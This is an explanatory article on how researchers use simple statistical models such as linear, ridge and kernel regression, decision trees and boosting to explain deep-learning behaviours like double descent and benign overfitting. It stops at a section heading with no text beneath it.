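# Using small statistical models to explain the behaviour of large neural networks

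## Why researchers study older statistical models in place of large networks

A neural network is a statistical model that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into a prediction through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers used in this arithmetic, called parameters or weights, until the network's predictions match a set of examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, predict the next word of a text, and the largest have more than a trillion parameters. Nobody has a full explanation of why these networks work as well as they do. Some researchers approach the question indirectly by studying a small, well-understood statistical model, such as linear regression or a decision tree, that shows the same behaviour as the large network. They work out what causes the behaviour in the simple model, then check whether that cause also operates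 in the large network. A simple model used in this way is a proxy model.

Researchers study older statistical models even though anyone who has a large network's files can read every number in it. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI publicly released the weights of Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters; Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* put their size at roughly 1.4 terabytes. Researchers who train a network themselves can also record every activation (an intermediate value that the network computes from an input) and every gradient (the direction in which changing the weights alters the error fastest), as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity rather than opacity.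 The weights, the data and the training procedure interact nonlinearly and in a huge number of dimensions, so a complete list of the weights gives almost no idea of what they do together.

Mechanistic interpretability addresses that complexity directly by trying to reverse-engineer a network's computation from its weights and activations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that even on short, simple prompts the company's method captured only a fraction of the computation, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from complete reverse-engineering, which still looked far out of reach.

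MIT Technology Review reported in March 2024 that large language models are too complex to study directly, so some researchers trying to explain them experiment on smaller, older kinds of statistical model that they understand better. They train these proxies under various conditions and on various kinds of data. The article named Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego; Boaz Barak of Harvard, then on secondment to OpenAI; and Hattie Zhou of the University of Montreal and Apple. It cautioned that such experiments help researchers develop new theories, but the theories may not hold for larger models, because many of the strange behaviours arise from complexity that the proxies lack. Belkin told the magazine that his group's theory had seemed to explain the basics until people built models that could speak 100 languages, at which point "we understand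 nothing at all".

### Training error, test error and the U-shaped curve

Most of the behaviours that puzzle researchers are departures from classical statistics, so the classical account comes first. Suppose we want to predict the monthly rent of a flat from its floor area and have three examples: 30 square metres at 600 euros, 50 at 900 and 70 at 1,500. A straight line fitted to these points has two parameters, its height and its slope. The training error is the average squared gap between the line and the three known rents. The test error is the same average over flats that were not used to fit the line. The test error is the one that matters, because the line is meant to predict rents we don't already know.

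A model's training error is usually lower than its error on new data, because the fitting procedure chose the parameters to make training error small. A University of Washington course shows this with data on 442 diabetes patients, half for fitting and half for testing. A model that predicts the same value for every patient has a training error of 5,524 and a test error of 6,352. Using body mass index and one blood measurement reduces these to 3,004 and 3,453. Using all the measurements gives 2,640 and 3,224, so the remaining variables reduce the error much less than those two did.

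More parameters can also do harm. Real data contain noise, meaning variation that the inputs cannot predict, and a sufficiently flexible curve can bend through every training point, accidents included. It then has a perfect record on the training data and predicts new cases badly. Statisticians call this overfitting, and they account for it by splitting the expected test error into parts. In the version that Tibshirani and Wasserman (2015) teach in *Modeling Basics*, the expected squared error at an input $x$ is

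$$\sigma^2 + \big(f(x) - E[\hat f(x)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big)$$

where $f$ is the true relationship, $\hat f$ is the fitted model, and the average runs over all the training sets that chance might have supplied. The term $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, which no model can remove. The middle term is the squared bias, the amount by which the model is wrong on average, as a straight line must be if the truth is a curve. The last term is the variance: how much the fitted model would change with a different training set.

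Tibshirani and Wasserman's example is the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts the average answer of the $k$ training examples closest to the new case. Its variance is $\sigma^2/k$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the answers. With $k = 1$, every training point is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is zero, but the variance is $\sigma^2$ and the expected test error is at least $2\sigma^2$. With $k = 10$, the variance drops to $\sigma^2/10$, but the bias probably rises because some of the ten neighbours are less similar to the new case.

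The same trade-off occurs as a model gains parameters. Bias falls and variance grows, so their sum follows a U-shaped curve. Test error falls while the model is too simple for the data, then rises once the model begins to fit noise. The practical advice was to stop near the bottom of the curve, either by limiting the number of parameters or through regularisation, which is any penalty or training choice that favours simpler fits. The textbook corollary was that a model with zero training error has overfitted and will typically do poorly on new data. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) cites this view as still widely accepted.

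### The older models

Most of the proxies come from six methods. The three flats are enough to show how each method works, with a flat of 60 square metres as the new case.

Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, using the weights and constant that minimise the squared training error. For the three flats, the best line gives 1,000 euros at 50 square metres and rises by 22.50 euros per square metre, so it predicts 1,225 euros for the new flat.

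Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. This penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero. With $\lambda = 100$ and no penalty on the intercept, the slope drops from 22.50 to 20 and the predicted rent drops to 1,200 euros. The line fits the three known rents slightly worse but is less sensitive to random variation in them.

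Kernel regression predicts using a measure of similarity between examples, called the kernel. It multiplies the new case's similarity to each stored example by a coefficient for that example, then adds up the results. Fitting means finding the coefficients. If similarity halves with every 10 square metres of difference, and the method fits deviations from the average rent of 1,000 euros, the curve can pass exactly through all three known rents. It then gives 1,160 euros at 60 square metres.

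A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average of the training examples in the same group, or leaf. The best single question here is whether the flat is larger than 60 square metres. The new flat is not, so the tree predicts the average rent of the two smaller training flats, 750 euros. A tree with three leaves would put each training flat in its own leaf and reproduce every known rent.

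A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data. If a sample leaves out the 50-square-metre flat, the resulting tree splits at 50 square metres and predicts 1,500 euros for the new flat. Averaging this with the prediction of the tree above gives 1,125 euros.

Gradient boosting also combines trees, but builds them in sequence, fitting each to the errors left by the model so far. It might start by predicting the average rent, which misses the three flats by −400, −100 and +500 euros. Adding a two-leaf tree fitted to those errors, at half strength, changes them to −275, +25 and +250, and the next tree is fitted to these remaining errors.

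### Three uses of a proxy model

Researchers turn to these models for different reasons, and the reason determines what a result can say about a neural network.

One reason researchers study older statistical models is that some can be solved exactly. Ridge regression without a separate constant has the coefficients $(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$, where $X$ is the table of inputs, $y$ the list of known answers, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty and $I$ the identity matrix. With assumptions about how the data arise, a theorist can derive the expected test error from this formula and see how it depends on the number of examples, the noise or the penalty, without training anything. Kernel regression has a similar formula. Deep networks generally do not. Their weights result from a long series of small adjustments and depend on their starting values. Simon and colleagues compare the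 solvable models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists solve completely to build intuition about systems they cannot solve.

Researchers can also use a proxy that lacks some ingredient of deep learning to test whether a behaviour depends on that ingredient. Deep networks were known to fit their training data exactly and still predict well, which seemed to contradict the U-shaped curve of test error against model complexity. In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) trained kernel machines, a family of methods that includes kernel regression, to zero or near-zero training error on six real and two synthetic datasets. These models also predicted well, even when a large share of the training labels was corrupted. A kernel machine amounts to a two-layer network whose first layer never changes, so they concluded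 that depth was unlikely to play a significant part in the effect. They also argued that progress on deep networks would be difficult until researchers understood kernel methods better.

Other theorists keep the depth but remove the nonlinearity. In an ordinary network, each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and then applies a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Without that function, the result is a deep linear network, $W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1 x$, which can represent only what linear regression can. It trains differently from linear regression, however, because its weights multiply one another. Simon and colleagues report that such networks still learn the components of a task one after another, strongest first, with sharp transitions in between, so learning in stages does not require nonlinear layers.

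The remaining use is approximation, in which researchers replace a particular network with a simpler model that gives nearly the same outputs. If the weights change only a little during training, the network's output is close to its initial value plus the output's initial gradient times the change in the weights. That expression is linear in the weights, so training it is a form of linear regression with the gradients as inputs. Simon and colleagues note that any architecture behaves this way in suitable limits, for example when its layers are extremely wide and its starting weights have the right scale. The linear version lacks feature learning, which is the change in a network's internal representation of its inputs during training. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) claims more broadly that the standard training method always produces something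 close to a kernel machine, with a kernel that depends on the path the weights took. Such claims can be checked directly by giving both models the same input and comparing their outputs.

The same mathematical object can be a simplified stand-in for a network or an approximation to one that somebody might actually train. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) groups both as "kernel-like models", whose inner weights stay at their random starting values. In the stand-in, the theorist freezes these weights by design, whereas in the approximation, the network is so wide that training hardly moves them.

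Using an older statistical model as a proxy for a large network is different from training a smaller copy of that network, although the magazine's phrase about "smaller (and older)" models could suggest they are the same. Interpretability researchers often work on small copies. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they have carried out their most detailed analyses on networks of only a few layers, and that extending the methods to the largest models is perhaps the field's main obstacle. Engineers also tune training settings on a small network and then use them on a large one. A small copy keeps the nonlinear layers and the feature learning, so the doubt about any result is whether it holds at greater size. Adding parameters to a proxy such as a linear regression never turns it into a language model, so a result found there needs a separate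 argument or experiment before anyone applies it to one. However, a proxy allows calculations that a small copy seldom does.

### Double descent

Double descent, the puzzle that made this strategy prominent, is a pattern in which test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as a model gets more parameters, more training or more data. Belkin and Hsu's group described it in 2018 and, according to *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), coined the name, though *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) lists related work going back to 1989. The group fitted models of increasing size to images of handwritten digits. Test error first followed the U-shaped curve described in textbooks, then peaked at the interpolation threshold, where a model first becomes able to fit its training data exactly. As they added more parameters, the error fell again, typically to below the bottom of the U.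 They saw this in a two-layer neural network, in random forests and in a model with a fixed, random first layer. With 10,000 training images, the error of this last model peaked at 10,000 random features, where it could not classify new digits at all. Only the model's last layer has adjustable weights, so fitting it is linear regression, and theorists could try to derive the second descent with tools they already had.

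## Double descent and harmless overfitting in linear regression

Linear regression also shows double descent, and it is simple enough that a short formula gives the whole error curve. The formula explains the peak and shows that the second descent can end at a much higher error than the first, so double descent alone is no reason to prefer the larger model.

### Why the error peaks when parameters equal examples

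A straight line has two parameters, so it is at the interpolation threshold when there are two training examples. Suppose rents average 18 euros per square metre. The first training flat has 50 square metres and rents for 900 euros, the average for its size. The second has 70 square metres and rents for 1,300 euros, 40 more than average. The line through both points rises by 20 euros per square metre, close to the true 18, and overestimates the average rent of a 100-square-metre flat by 100 euros.

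Now suppose the second flat has 51 square metres and again costs 40 euros too much, at 958 euros. The line through the two points rises by 58 euros per square metre and predicts 3,800 euros for a flat that should cost 1,800. The noise is the same as before, but it changes the slope by 40 euros divided by the difference in floor area, which has shrunk from 20 square metres to 1.

The same division happens in any least-squares fit. Let $X$ be the table of inputs, with $n$ rows for the examples and $p$ columns for the inputs. Its singular values $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ measure how much the training examples vary along different directions, each direction being a weighted combination of the inputs. Least squares finds the coefficient for a direction by dividing the matching part of the answers by $s_i$, and this divides the noise by $s_i$ as well. Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ therefore adds

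$$\sigma^2 \sum_i \frac{1}{s_i^2}$$

to the expected squared error of the coefficients. One singular value close to zero is enough to make this sum enormous. Mathematicians call such a table nearly singular.

The table of inputs becomes nearly singular as $p$ approaches $n$. With 100 examples and 10 independent, normally distributed inputs of variance 1, the singular values lie roughly between 7 and 13, so the fit shrinks the noise in every direction. With 100 examples and 100 inputs, they range from about 0.1 to 20, and the fit multiplies the noise in the weakest direction by about 10. Only one set of coefficients reproduces all the answers when $p = n$, so any exact fit includes this amplified noise. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (Lafon and Thomas, 2021) shows that, for normally distributed inputs, the expected test error is infinite when $p$ is $n-1$, $n$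 or $n+1$.

Beyond the threshold, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and the result depends on which one the method picks. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients:

$$\hat\beta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y.$$

With more inputs, the fit can spread the same answer over more coefficients, so each can be smaller. Suppose a single training example has the answer 12 and all its inputs equal 1. With one input, the coefficient has to be 12, and its square is 144. With two inputs, the minimum-norm solution is 6 and 6, with a sum of squares of 72. With three, it is 4, 4 and 4, with a sum of 48. The singular values also move away from zero again as inputs are added. With 100 examples and 400 inputs, they lie roughly between 10 and 30. The error from noise therefore falls as the model grows, which produces the second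 descent.

Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure used to train neural networks, reaches the minimum-norm solution if every coefficient starts at zero. Each step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the coefficients, so the coefficients never move in a direction along which the training data do not vary. Only the minimum-norm solution fits the data exactly and has no component in those directions. If the coefficients start elsewhere, they may have such a component, and training will not change it. Ridge regression also approaches the minimum-norm solution as its penalty shrinks to zero, which is why statisticians call minimum-norm least squares "ridgeless".

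### The error curve for uncorrelated inputs

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated the error for very large $n$ and $p$. In their simplest case, the answers are a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The signal strength $r^2$ is the sum of the squared true coefficients. Writing $g = p/n$ for the number of parameters per example, the excess error (the test error minus the unavoidable $\sigma^2$) is

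$$\begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{g}{1-g} & \text{for } g<1,\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac1g\right)+\sigma^2\,\dfrac{1}{g-1} & \text{for } g>1. \end{cases}$$

Below the threshold, the fit is unbiased, so all of the excess error is variance. Above the threshold, the term with $r^2$ is squared bias. The $n$ training examples span only $n$ of the $p$ dimensions, so the minimum-norm solution recovers on average only a fraction $n/p = 1/g$ of the signal. The term with $\sigma^2$ is the variance, which shrinks as $g$ grows.

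With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $r^2 = 5$, the formula gives the following values. The last column shows the expected sum of squared fitted coefficients, calculated from a companion formula. This sum would be 5 if the fitted coefficients equalled the true ones.

| Parameters per example, $g$ | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error | Sum of squared coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
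| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

The error falls steeply after the peak but never returns to 1, its value with half as many parameters as examples. Beyond the threshold, it reaches a minimum of about 3.5 near $g = 1.8$, then climbs towards 5, the excess error of a model that always predicts zero. At $g = 10$, noise adds almost no error, but the fit recovers only a tenth of the signal. With a weaker signal, $r^2 \le \sigma^2$, every model beyond the threshold does worse than always predicting zero.

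The task behind these numbers gets harder as the model grows, which does not happen when an engineer widens a neural network. In the formula, $p$ counts both the inputs that influence the answer and the coefficients in the model, so raising $p$ while holding $r^2$ constant spreads the same signal over more inputs.

### Settings in which the larger model wins

The result changes if the task stays fixed and small models leave out relevant inputs, which statisticians call misspecification. Lafon and Thomas plot a case with 40 examples and 100 inputs, all relevant, where the model uses a random selection of $p$ inputs. The squared true coefficients sum to 1 and the noise variance is 0.04. Their formula gives an expected test error of 1.04 with no inputs, 1.7 with 20 and about 26 with 38. The error falls to 1.6 with 60 inputs, 0.9 with 80 and 0.67 with all 100. The best model therefore uses all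 100 inputs and has two and a half times as many parameters as examples.

The larger model predicts better here because omitted inputs act as noise. Adding an input turns some of that noise into signal, and the surplus coefficients reduce the harm from the remaining noise. This example has no first descent because each input accounts for only 1% of the signal, so the first inputs added increase error through variance more than they reduce it by capturing signal.

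Hastie and colleagues studied a version in which there are always more relevant inputs to add, and the share of the signal that the model misses falls as a power of $1+g$. If this share falls slowly and the signal is stronger than the noise, the error is lowest beyond the threshold, though the gain can be small. With $r^2 = 5$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a missing share of $1/(1+g)$, the lowest excess error is about 4.6, at roughly five parameters per example, and the error rises again in larger models. Always predicting zero gives an excess error of 5, and no model below the threshold does better.

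Strongly correlated inputs can remove that final rise. Suppose a flat's rent depends on its size and location, which we don't observe directly. Instead, we have hundreds of rough indicators, such as the number of windows, the heating bill and the distance to the nearest station. Each indicator is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden quantities, and the noise averages out as we add more indicators. In Hastie and colleagues' model of this situation, the prediction error keeps falling as inputs are added beyond the threshold and is lowest with infinitely many inputs.

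Correlation among the inputs changes the curve much only if the signal lies along the directions in which the inputs vary most, as it does when a few hidden quantities drive both the inputs and the answer. If the signal is spread evenly over all directions, the curve resembles the one for uncorrelated inputs. Hastie and colleagues point out that their hidden-variable model matches the behaviour of neural networks, whose error often keeps falling with size. However, only the shape of the curve matches, and several mechanisms could produce that shape.

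### Observations of the peak before 2018

Statisticians and physicists saw much of this in linear models long before deep networks made it prominent. Trunk reported in 1979 that performance can worsen when we would expect it to improve. In 1991 LeCun and colleagues analysed how the error of unregularised linear regression can rise with the number of examples, and traced the rise to how the inputs vary in different directions. Others proved, for particular settings, that the minimum-norm solution improves as soon as one moves away from the peak.

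Duin, who worked on a linear classifier equivalent to minimum-norm regression, was the first to publish curves from real data that look much like the double-descent curves of 2018. According to *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, such plots of error against complexity are also called feature curves. Skurichina and Duin then found that adding random inputs could improve a classifier exactly at the threshold. Those inputs carry no information about the answer, so the improvement must come from moving the model away from the peak. One of the early papers had also shown that regularisation helps.

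### Regularisation removes the peak

The same peak appears if the model stays fixed and the dataset grows, because $g$ then falls through 1 from above. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) show this in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* for 500 uncorrelated inputs, with $r^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. By the large-sample formula, the excess error is 0.75 with 250 examples. Increasing the dataset to 450 examples roughly triples the error to 2.35, and increasing it to 1,000 reduces the error to 0.25.

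Ridge regression prevents this by changing the division that causes the peak. Least squares multiplies a component of the noise by $1/s_i$, whereas ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ multiplies it by $s_i/(s_i^2+\lambda)$. This factor never exceeds $1/(2\sqrt\lambda)$, however small the singular value. The penalty also shrinks the signal, so the best $\lambda$ balances that loss against the reduction in noise. For uncorrelated, normally distributed inputs, Nakkiran and colleagues show that the best $\lambda$ is $p\sigma^2/r^2$, whatever the number of examples. In the case with 500 inputs, this gives $\lambda = 125$, and the fit can multiply noise by at most 0.045.

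With this penalty, the expected excess error is

$$E\left[\sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{\sigma^2}{s_i^2+\lambda}\right],$$

where directions without any training data have $s_i = 0$. Adding an example to the table never lowers a singular value. Each term in the sum therefore falls or stays the same, and more data cannot raise the expected error. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a similar result for model size, in a setting where the model sees a random projection of a larger set of inputs: with the best penalty for each size, a larger model is never worse on average.

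In the earlier example with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $r^2 = 5$, Hastie and colleagues' formula for the best ridge penalty gives excess errors of 0.7, 1.6, 2.0, 3.1 and 4.6 at the five values of $g$ in the table. With this penalty, the error no longer peaks but rises as the task spreads over more inputs.

Both theorems hold for any finite number of examples and any true coefficients, but they assume normally distributed inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable, a linear relationship, noise of constant variance and the best possible penalty. The last assumption is fairly mild, because Hastie and colleagues prove that, in large samples with uncorrelated inputs, a penalty chosen by predicting each training example from the others works as well as the best one.

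The remaining assumptions matter more. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a case with two inputs in which tuned ridge regression gets worse with more data. In 98% of examples, only the first input is active and the answer is exactly 1; in the other 2%, only the second is active and the answer is 20 or −20 at random. Going from one training example to two raises the expected test error from below 8.157 to above 8.179, because the same penalty applies to both coefficients, although one needs almost no shrinkage and the other needs a great deal. The increase is tiny, but it rules out a general theorem that more data helps tuned ridge regression. For correlated normal inputs, they conjectured that tuned ridge regression always improves with more data and checked this numerically in many cases.

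They then tested this on image classifiers. In a model with a fixed, random first layer, the best penalty removed the peak as either the model or the dataset grew. They also trained five-layer convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Without enough weight decay (the neural-network counterpart of the ridge penalty), the error showed double descent. With the best weight decay for each width, the error fell almost steadily as width increased. This supports the explanation from regression, since the same remedy works in a network that learns its own features. It also means that a double-descent curve partly reflects how little regularisation the experimenter used.

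Regularisation can change which model size works best. In Hastie and colleagues' misspecified example, tuned ridge regression does best with about as many parameters as data points, where the minimum-norm solution does worst. In their hidden-variable model, however, the best ridge penalty for a very large model is zero, even though the answers contain noise.

### Benign overfitting

In benign overfitting, a model reproduces its noisy training answers and still predicts new data well. An exact fit that needs no penalty, despite noisy data, is one example. Double descent does not guarantee benign overfitting. In the table above, the noise is nearly harmless in the model with ten parameters per example, but that model also loses most of the signal. Benign overfitting needs a few strong directions that carry the signal and many weak ones that can absorb the noise.

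Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 10 directions along which the inputs have variance 1, and 100,000 further directions with variance 0.0001. Each weak direction is negligible on its own, but together they give each training example a random pattern almost perpendicular to every other example's. The minimum-norm solution uses these patterns to reproduce the noise in each answer. A new example's pattern barely overlaps with those of the training examples, so the memorised noise hardly affects its prediction.

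The weak directions also regularise the strong ones. Their variances add up to 10, and they have about the same effect on the strong coefficients as a ridge penalty of 10. This penalty is small compared with the 1,000 examples, so the fit keeps nearly all of the signal.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens. Let $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \cdots$ be the variances of the inputs along their separate directions. The group used two measures of how many weak directions remain after setting aside the strongest $k$:

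$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i}{\mu_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\mu_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i^2}.$$

If all the remaining directions are equally strong, both measures simply count them. If a few dominate, both are smaller. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a fixed multiple of $n$; it marks the boundary between strong and weak directions. The excess error caused by noise is then, up to constant factors,

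$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

The first term is the usual error from estimating $k^*$ coefficients from $n$ examples, and the second is the error that memorised noise adds to new predictions. In the example above, $k^* = 10$ and $R_{k^*} = 100{,}000$, so each term is 0.01 and the noise adds only about 2% of its variance to the test error.

For inputs scaled so that the strongest direction has variance 1, Bartlett and colleagues call a problem benign if

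$$\frac{r_0}{n}\to 0,\qquad \frac{k^*}{n}\to 0,\qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\to 0$$

as the number of examples grows. In words, the total variance of the inputs must be small compared with $n$, so that the fit does not lose the signal. There must be few strong directions compared with $n$, and the weak directions must far outnumber the examples without a handful of them dominating. A model with fewer parameters than examples can never meet this condition.

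These requirements conflict, since the weak directions must be numerous but their total variance must be small. With infinitely many directions and a fixed distribution of inputs, very few patterns of variance meet both. If $\mu_k$ falls as $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, overfitting is benign only for $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$. The requirements are much easier to meet when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. Even if the main variances fall off exponentially, adding a small, equal amount of variance in every direction is enough, provided that the total added is small relative to $n$ but not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues regard this second case as the typical one.

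The theorem assumes that the inputs to the linear regression are built from independent components. Bartlett and colleagues state that it does not directly cover even very wide neural networks that behave almost linearly during training, because their features violate this assumption. They suggest that slowly decaying variances in a large but finite number of dimensions might matter in deep networks too, but leave proving this as an open problem. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) recovers their criteria when the method minimises the usual sum of squared coefficients, but finds that normal and non-normal data can give very different answers when it minimises the sum of absolute values instead.

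### Kernel machines that fit noisy labels

The kernel experiments of Belkin and colleagues had shown harmless overfitting in practice a year before this theory. Their method also selects a minimum-norm solution, using a norm that the kernel defines. To know how well any classifier could possibly do, they built datasets with known noise. If someone replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels with random ones drawn from $k$ classes, the best classifier stays the same, but its measured error rises to

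$$\varepsilon\,\frac{k-1}{k}+(1-\varepsilon)e,$$

where $e$ is its error on clean labels.

On two well-separated classes in 50 dimensions, kernel machines that fitted every training label had the best possible error with 1% label noise and a slightly higher error with 10%. When the classes were moved so close together that even the best classifier would be wrong 15.9% of the time, exact fits came within 5% of the best possible error, with or without added noise. On handwritten digits with 80% of the labels randomised, the formula gives a best achievable error of 72% or slightly more, against 90% for guessing, and the kernel machines still performed well above chance.

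This is a problem for the simplest account of the second descent, in which a larger model does better because its coefficients are smaller. In the first of these datasets, 1% label noise increased the norm of the solution more than tenfold with almost no effect on accuracy. Belkin and colleagues proved that, for smooth kernels such as the Gaussian, the norm of any solution that fits noisy labels with a margin grows almost exponentially with the size of the dataset. Most existing guarantees on test error depend on that norm and so become useless. A small norm may still be a good criterion for choosing among exact fits to the same data, but its absolute size is a poor guide to how well the chosen fit will predict.

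The theory of Bartlett and colleagues does not explain the near-optimal results with Gaussian kernels either. They note that the variances associated with these kernels fall almost exponentially, whereas their examples of benign overfitting with infinitely many directions need variances that fall very slowly. This does not contradict the results, because their theorem does not strictly apply to kernels.

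Belkin and colleagues also compared how long different kernels take to memorise random labels. On the digits, the Laplacian kernel, which has a sharp point where the Gaussian is smooth, took 7 passes through the data to fit random labels, compared with 4 for the real ones. Neural networks show a similarly modest increase. The Gaussian kernel took 873 passes, compared with 20. But the two kernels predicted new data about equally well, so how easily a kernel memorises noise seems to have little to do with its accuracy on real labels.

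### Wilson's case that deep learning is not exceptional

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, concludes from results like these that benign overfitting, double descent and the success of overparameterised models are neither special to neural networks nor especially mysterious. He explains them through soft inductive biases, which allow any solution but favour some over others that fit the data equally well. A hard bias, by contrast, excludes some solutions altogether, as a straight-line model excludes every curve.

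His main illustration is a polynomial of order 150, which has 151 coefficients. Fitted without any preference to a small dataset, it could overfit badly. Wilson adds a penalty that grows with the order of each term,

$$\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma>1,$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. High powers are now expensive, so the fit uses them only if the data require it. The same model gives sensible curves for simple and for complicated data, and can also fit pure noise perfectly. In a further test on three problems with varying amounts of data, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every sample size. On small datasets it behaved like the simple model, and on large ones like the flexible model.

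Wilson's other demonstration revisits a well-known 2016 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks could fit CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, even with random labels in place of the real ones. Many researchers took this as evidence that theories of generalisation needed rethinking, because it was unclear why a model able to memorise anything would predict well. Wilson obtained the same pattern with a Gaussian process, a probabilistic form of kernel regression. It fitted the noisy labels perfectly and still classified new images reasonably well. Although the model could fit both real and random labels, it gave the real ones a higher probability before training, and this probability fell as Wilson altered more of the labels.

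He argues that decades-old theory already covers this behaviour. One bound applies to any countable set of possible solutions $h$, each given a weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data. For error rates, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)}+\log\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

The bound depends on the weight given to the solution that training found, not on the number of solutions the model could represent. One can give more weight to solutions that compress into small files. If a classifier trained on 50,000 images compresses to 5,000 bits, then with 99% probability its test error is at most about 19 percentage points above its training error. A classifier that has memorised 50,000 random labels will not compress nearly as far, so its bound is uninformative, which is correct because memorising random labels does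 not help to predict new ones. Wilson reports that researchers have obtained informative bounds of this kind for models with billions of parameters.

The polynomial and the Gaussian process show that harmless overfitting does not require a neural network. They are weaker evidence about its cause in neural networks, because Wilson wrote the preference for simple solutions into the polynomial's penalty by hand. In a deep network, any such preference has to come from the architecture and the training procedure. The compression bounds help because they apply to the trained network itself. They show that training found a compressible solution, but they don't explain why.

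Wilson lists several properties that still make neural networks relatively distinctive, and he does not claim that deep learning is fully understood. One is representation learning, also called feature learning. Another is mode connectivity, which means that paths of consistently low error often link the solutions of separate training runs. A third is that a single kind of model can work across many different tasks, including by learning from examples in its input without changing its weights. Representation learning is the most relevant to the regression results, because least squares, ridge regression and kernel machines all take their features as given. Hastie and colleagues caution that learning the features could significantly change how an exact fit behaves.

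## Double descent in trees and boosting, and the dispute over counting parameters

Linear regression has an error peak because the fit divides noise by singular values close to zero. A decision tree only averages the answers in a leaf, so it cannot amplify noise in this way. Belkin and colleagues nevertheless obtained the same curve from trees and from boosting, and argued that double descent occurs in flexible models generally. A later reanalysis showed that the peak for trees and boosting comes from the order in which Belkin and colleagues added parameters. The reanalysis also made this argument for linear regression, though less strongly, and proposed a way of counting parameters that makes all three curves U-shaped again.

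### How Belkin and colleagues built their curves

Tracing a double-descent curve requires a model whose number of parameters can keep increasing. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has only 784 pixels, so ordinary linear regression on the pixels can use at most 784 inputs. The group therefore used random Fourier features, in which each new input is a wave, such as a cosine, of a randomly weighted sum of the pixels. As the number of features grows, the model approaches kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel, which predicted better in this experiment than any finite number of features. The error and the norm of the coefficients both peaked at the interpolation threshold, then fell. The curve had the same shape on small photographs, house numbers, speech recordings and newsgroup posts.

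Belkin and colleagues explained the second descent by smoothness. A larger set of features allows more exact fits, some of them smoother than any possible with fewer features, and the minimum-norm rule picks a smooth one. They illustrated this with ten data points and a simpler kind of random feature. The fit with 4,000 features was visibly smoother than the fit with 40, and its coefficient norm, rescaled for the number of features, was about 159, compared with 695 for the fit with 40.

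For trees, they measured size by the number of leaves. A tree cannot have more leaves than training examples, and it often stops growing earlier because every leaf contains a single class. To increase the size further, they averaged several fully grown trees and counted all their leaves. The trees differed because each split could use only a random subset of the pixels. Unlike in a standard random forest, every tree in the main experiment was trained on all the training examples, so a single tree could fit them exactly. Test error first fell and then rose as the single tree grew, and it fell again as they added trees.

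In the boosting experiment, each tree had at most ten leaves, and the model added 85% of each new tree's correction, a high rate chosen to fit the data quickly. Once the model fitted the training data, no more trees were added, and several independently trained boosted models were averaged instead. The peak was less apparent at a rate of 10%, which the paper attributed to regularisation.

Belkin and colleagues acknowledged that they had defined the size of a forest in a "hybrid" way, but they did not test whether the second descent depended on that choice.

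### Separating the two ways of adding parameters

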